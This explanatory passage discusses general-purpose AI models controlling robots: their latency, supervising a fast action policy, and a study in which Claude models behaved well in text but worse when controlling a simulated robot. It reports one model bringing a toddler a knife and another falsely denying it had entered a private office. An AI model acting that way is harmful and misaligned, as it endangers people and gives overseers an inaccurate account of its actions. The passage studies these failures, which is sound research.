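Such models are too slow to do some tasks alone. Astra used more than a million tokens per run in most of Zhou and colleagues' *LIBERO-Plus* tests, and Williams (2026) notes in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that it pauses for seconds between movements. A slipping cup would hit the floor before it responded. One compromise is to let a general-purpose model supervise a fast VLA. When Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tried this with Claude models, the combination did worse overall than the VLA alone, but the strongest supervisors helped on tasks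 that the VLA couldn't do by itself.

### Safe in text, unsafe with a robot

General-purpose models can also fail in a way that a cup-grasping policy can't. Their developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, mostly in conversation, and this behaviour may not carry over to a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models first responded to a written description of each scenario, then controlled a simulated robot in it.

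The models nearly always behaved well in text, but with the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these figures don't estimate how often such failures would happen in ordinary use.

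The two failures may need different remedies. A written description can state that there is a knife and a toddler, but a model controlling a robot has to recognise both and keep track of them. If it brings the knife because it has mistaken it for something else, better perception would prevent the mistake. Better perception would help less with the denials, because the model already had good reason to think that the robot had been in the office. In that case, the model's honesty in text did not carry over to its reports about the robot.
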